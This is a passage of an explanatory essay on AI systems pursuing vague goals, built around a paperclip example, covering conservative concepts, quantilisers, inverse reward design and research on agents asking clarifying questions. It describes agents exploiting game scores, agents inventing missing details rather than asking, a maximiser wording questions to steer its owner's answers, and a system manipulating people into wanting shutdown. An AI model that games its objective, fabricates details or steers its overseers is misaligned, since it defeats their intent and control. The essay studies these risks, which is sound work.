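Taylor and colleagues also discuss conservative concepts, which leave out edge cases and highly untypical examples. They imagine training a system to make screwdrivers by showing it 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other things. The simplest rule that separates the two sets may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which could be cheaper to make. The narrowest rule includes only the 10,000 originals, so the system would make nothing because it can't copy them exactly. A conservative concept lies between these two rules.

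Suppose the owner shows the machine ordinary clips that weigh from 0.9 to 1.1 grams, and it learns to accept only bent steel wire within that range. A maximiser will make every clip at 0.9 grams, for a total of about 1,111,000. It still goes to the edge of the rule, but objects at that edge are now clearly clips. The owner doesn't need to know where the borderline region begins.

Staying among the clear cases also makes small errors less harmful. If the owner tries to set the true threshold and puts it slightly too low, he may lose the whole tonne, whereas if he aims for the clear cases and strays slightly outside them, he still gets clips that nearly every sharpening accepts. This seems to me the best argument for conservative concepts as an answer to vagueness. The drawback, as with a strict threshold, is that the machine won't make unusual clips the owner would have liked.

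The difficulty is deciding what counts as close to the examples. A five-gram jumbo clip is clearly a paperclip, so the owner may want to allow it. It weighs 4 grams more than a one-gram example, while a milligram clip weighs only 0.999 grams less, so any limit on the difference that admits the jumbo clip also admits the milligram clip. If the owner compares weights by ratio instead, the jumbo clip is five times as heavy as the example and the milligram clip is a thousandth as heavy, so a limit of a factor of ten admits only the jumbo clip. Both measures are natural, and choosing one settles much of where the boundary lies. The owner must also decide whether shape, material and strength matter, and how much each should count.

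Taylor and colleagues suggest having software identify the important features of the examples, then making new objects that match the examples on those features. They warn that the software might accept strange objects as matches. They add that training a system on correctly labelled strange objects does not fully solve this, partly because people may find such objects hard to judge. A conservative concept can exclude a borderline clip even though the clip has no correct label, because the owner loses little by never getting one.

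Taylor and colleagues also propose defining the concept as whatever the system classifies as unambiguously positive. A supervaluationist would call this the set of things that are paperclips on every sharpening. "Unambiguously" also has borderline cases, so the edge of that set is as inexact as the edge of "paperclip". The inexactness matters less here, because an object at that edge is at worst almost a clear case. Taylor and colleagues leave open what a reasonable conservative concept would be, and whether the idea describes one natural kind of thing.

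### Quantilisers

A different approach leaves the scoring rule alone and changes how the machine uses the scores. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It works in four steps:

1. Start from a distribution of actions that people trust. For the tonne, this could be the clip designs that factories use, each weighted by how common it is.
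2. Rank the designs by expected score.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution and discard the rest.
4. Pick one of the remaining designs at random, in proportion to its original weight.

If q is 1, the machine copies the factories. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximiser limited to designs that some factory uses.

Discarding the rest multiplies the probabilities of the remaining designs by 1/q, so for any design

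chance that the quantiliser picks it ≤ (chance in the trusted distribution) / q

With q at 0.01, the quantiliser has at most a one in ten million chance of picking a design that factories use once in a billion times. By the same reasoning, if every action does some hidden harm, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of sampling directly from the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, whereas a hard search for the highest score might leave only bad apples.

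The bound doesn't help if borderline designs are fairly common. Suppose 2 per cent of factory designs produce miniature clips of 20 milligrams, which are borderline paperclips, and the other 98 per cent produce clear paperclips with weights spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2 grams. The designs for miniature clips rank highest because they give the highest counts under a lenient threshold.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of a borderline design | Average number of clear clips from the tonne |
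|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 993,000 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 1,073,000 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 1,087,000 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 980,000 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

With q at 0.25, the owner gets on average about 9 per cent more clear clips than if the machine copied the factories. With q at 0.01, the machine always makes 50 million miniature clips. Each of these designs is as likely as the bound permits, because the doubtful designs score highest on a count objective.

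Taylor and colleagues think the main problem with quantilisers is finding a suitable distribution. It has to be safe to sample at random, and a random choice from its top 1 per cent has to be likely to succeed. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. For paperclips, whoever compiles the list of designs must decide whether to include miniature clips for dolls' houses, and so what counts as a paperclip. The answer needn't be exact, though. Borderline designs only need to make up a much smaller share of the list than q, and an owner could probably manage that without settling on a threshold.

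The guarantee also weakens with repeated choices. With q at 0.01, two choices can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times more likely. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. He splits the true value of an action into the score that the designer wrote down and a hidden part that she left out. If the hidden part can only lower the value, and the trusted actions lose at most k to it on average, then

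average true value ≥ average score − k/q

Under these conditions, no other strategy offers a better guarantee. In the factory-design example, the miniature clips score 50 million but count for nothing on a strict threshold, so k is 2 per cent of 50 million, or one million. With q at 0.02, the machine always picks them, and the bound is 50 million minus 50 million, or zero, which is exactly the number of clear clips the owner receives. If the score may also underrate some actions, copying or plain maximising gives the better guarantee, provided there is a limit to how far the score can overrate an action. Without such a limit, only copying gives any guarantee.

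When the target is vague, it is hard to say whether the machine overrates or underrates a clip. If the boundary of "clip" is drawn strictly, a count that includes miniature clips overrates them. If the machine's own threshold lies in the middle of the borderline region, it overrates some clips under stricter boundaries and underrates others under more lenient ones. An owner can avoid this mix of errors by ranking designs with the most lenient threshold he would accept, so that any error is an overestimate.

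Carey also tested quantilisers on altered versions of three computer games. In one, the real aim was to hop forward for as long as possible, but the agent's score measured how far it leaned forward. Agents trained to maximise such scores exploited them in all three games, and the quantilisers did better than these agents. Only the strictest quantiliser in the hopping game did substantially better than simple imitation of human players. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the maximising agents were the only baseline it beat in all three games.

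*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that weaker optimisation is unlikely to be a worthwhile safety measure, because it limits an agent's planning and ability everywhere, including where its objective is sound. It describes a more promising approach, in which agents are trained to look only a short way ahead and people approve their steps. Looking less far ahead wouldn't protect the tonne on its own, because the agent can choose a clip size in one step.

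### Treating the instruction as evidence

The machine might instead treat its written objective as imperfect. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the objective a designer writes as evidence about the true objective she had in mind. It assumes that her written objective works well in the situations she was thinking of. The machine considers many possible true objectives and gives more weight to those by which the written one would have led to good behaviour in those situations. In a new situation, it avoids outcomes on which the plausible objectives disagree.

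Suppose the programmer wrote "count the pieces of bent steel wire" for a machine that could only make one-gram clips. The rule would have led to the same million clips whichever of the three thresholds she had in mind, so the machine cannot infer from it which one she meant. If the machine started by giving the thresholds equal weight, each still has a weight of one third when the machine later gets finer wire. The three possible objectives give the same count for one-gram clips but different counts for milligram clips, so a cautious machine makes one-gram clips. With the same weights, a machine that maximised the expected count would make milligram clips, so the caution protects the owner more than the inference does.

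*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced reward hacking in the original experiments. It describes a further stage in which the system asks the user about states where its uncertainty is high. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* extends the method so that a designer can write a separate objective for each environment and the robot combines them.

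All this work assumes that there is a true objective to find. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says the designer knows it "implicitly", and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the same assumption. But an owner who has never thought about miniature clips knows no threshold, even implicitly. The machine can still use the same mathematics if it spreads its weights over sharpenings instead of possible facts, but more evidence can then mislead it. Suppose the owner writes a hundred rules for a hundred situations, with thresholds that vary by about 0.1 grams around an average of 0.3. If the machine treats each as a noisy report of one true threshold, it will conclude that the threshold is 0.3 grams, give or take 0.01, even though the owner is no clearer about what he means by "paperclip".

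Concept extrapolation, a related programme from Stuart Armstrong and others, aims to extend a goal learned in one setting to settings where the examples no longer determine what the goal is. A standard test is CoinRun, a computer game in which an agent trains on levels with a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin and reaching the far right earn the same reward, and agents often learn to head right rather than to collect the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an algorithm called ACE generalised successfully in this environment. The paper calls this a good start and says the method could scale to a full solution, though one success is slight evidence for that.

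*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the original difficulty more exact. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same best policies throughout training, and proves that training there may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The environment of the machine that can make only one-gram clips is ambiguous in this way, because the same policies are best under all three thresholds.

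CoinRun's designers know which goal they meant, so one level with the coin in the middle would be enough to distinguish it from the other. Taylor and colleagues tell a similar story about a network meant to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones. All the Soviet tanks in its photographs stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so it learned to detect the weather. A better system would detect the ambiguity and request the label of an American tank in sunshine. A 30-milligram clip would distinguish two thresholds just as well, but it may have no correct label. A system that extends concepts well can still list the sharpenings that fit its examples and choose clips that satisfy all of them.

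### When AI systems ask

A commenter on the post about 32 paperclips raised this problem by asking, "Now what's a paperclip?" He thought that after a few photographs, the machine's main uncertainty would be whether it had made what the user meant, and that any half-decent system would ask the user. Researchers have recently measured how often AI agents ask for such clarification.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from the instructions for tasks that language-model agents could do when fully specified. On one set of tasks, five models succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87 to 100 per cent of the originals. With one detail missing, they did so on 45 to 61 per cent, and letting them question a simulated user raised this by 11 to 32 percentage points. With two details missing, the success rate was 36 to 44 per cent without questions, and questions raised it by 27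 to 42 points.

Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague phrases instead of deleting them. Phrases such as "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a deletion may have helped them notice that something was missing. This is a bad sign for a word like "paperclip", which leaves no visible gap in a sentence. (Another of their phrases, "the file", is unclear for a different reason, since the user has one particular file in mind.)

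Agents also ask at the wrong time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) supplied missing information at different stages of a task. On one benchmark, when the goal was unclear, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40 per cent of tasks without clarification, 78 per cent if it came a tenth of the way through and 50 per cent if it came three-tenths of the way through. By seven-tenths, clarification no longer helped. In a separate test of 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so, on average, about halfway through, when a machine working on the tonne would already have cut half the wire.

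Newer models have since replaced these, and the habit comes partly from training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) notes that developers mainly train models to answer questions, and much less to judge when they need clarification. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents tended to invent missing details for their software tools instead of asking. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Scale AI rewarded a fairly small model for asking relevant questions and finding the real gaps in its instructions. Its questions and success rate improved, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task.

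Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that telling models to ask was not enough. The models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their remedy gives each question a reward based on

log p(correct answer | user's reply) − log p(correct answer)

where a separate, fixed model supplies the probabilities. A question earns more if the reply makes the correct answer look more likely.

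### Recovering an intention or forming one

This reward requires that a correct answer already exist when the agent asks its question. Pu and colleagues make the same assumption: their simulated user answers only from the deleted text and tells the agent to use its best judgement about everything else. Gulati and colleagues likewise supply the missing text word for word. So these experiments measure how well a question recovers an intention the user already had. For example, if the owner already wants his clips to hold ten sheets of paper, the machine can learn that by asking.

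A question about the lightest acceptable clip may instead make him form an intention, and his answer could then depend on how the machine asks. Suppose it starts with a one-gram clip and keeps asking whether a clip 1 per cent lighter would still do. An owner who sees no reason to object to any single step will have accepted a clip lighter than a milligram after 688 questions. If the machine starts with a milligram clip and keeps asking whether one 1 per cent heavier would still be too small, the same owner may end up rejecting ordinary clips. No real owner would answer that many questions, but even one question can suggest an answer. "Would 50 milligrams be all right?" encourages a lower threshold than "How heavy does a clip need to be before you would use it?"

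*Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which questions help with software tasks and whether users can answer them, again with a simulated user. A simulated user with a fixed answer can't be used to test steering, because no wording can change that answer. Researchers would need to ask people who have not made up their minds the same question in different ways.

Steering an answer through the wording of a question matters more when the questioner is a maximiser. If the owner's answer sets the minimum weight for a clip, wording that lowers it from 100 milligrams to 10 raises the yield from 10 million clips to 100 million. The machine would have reason to choose its wording, like the size of its clips, to increase the yield. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a system rewarded for shutting down when people want it to gains by making them want it to shut down.

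The owner can reduce this risk by having somebody else write the questions, or by fixing them before the machine has information about how the answers affect its score. He should also be free to answer that he hasn't decided, in which case the machine should make only things that are clearly paperclips. Gulati and colleagues' results suggest asking about a clip's purpose early. A question that requires a new decision can wait until he has samples to look at, provided the machine hasn't yet committed the metal. Ten samples of each of the three sizes would use about 11 grams of the tonne.
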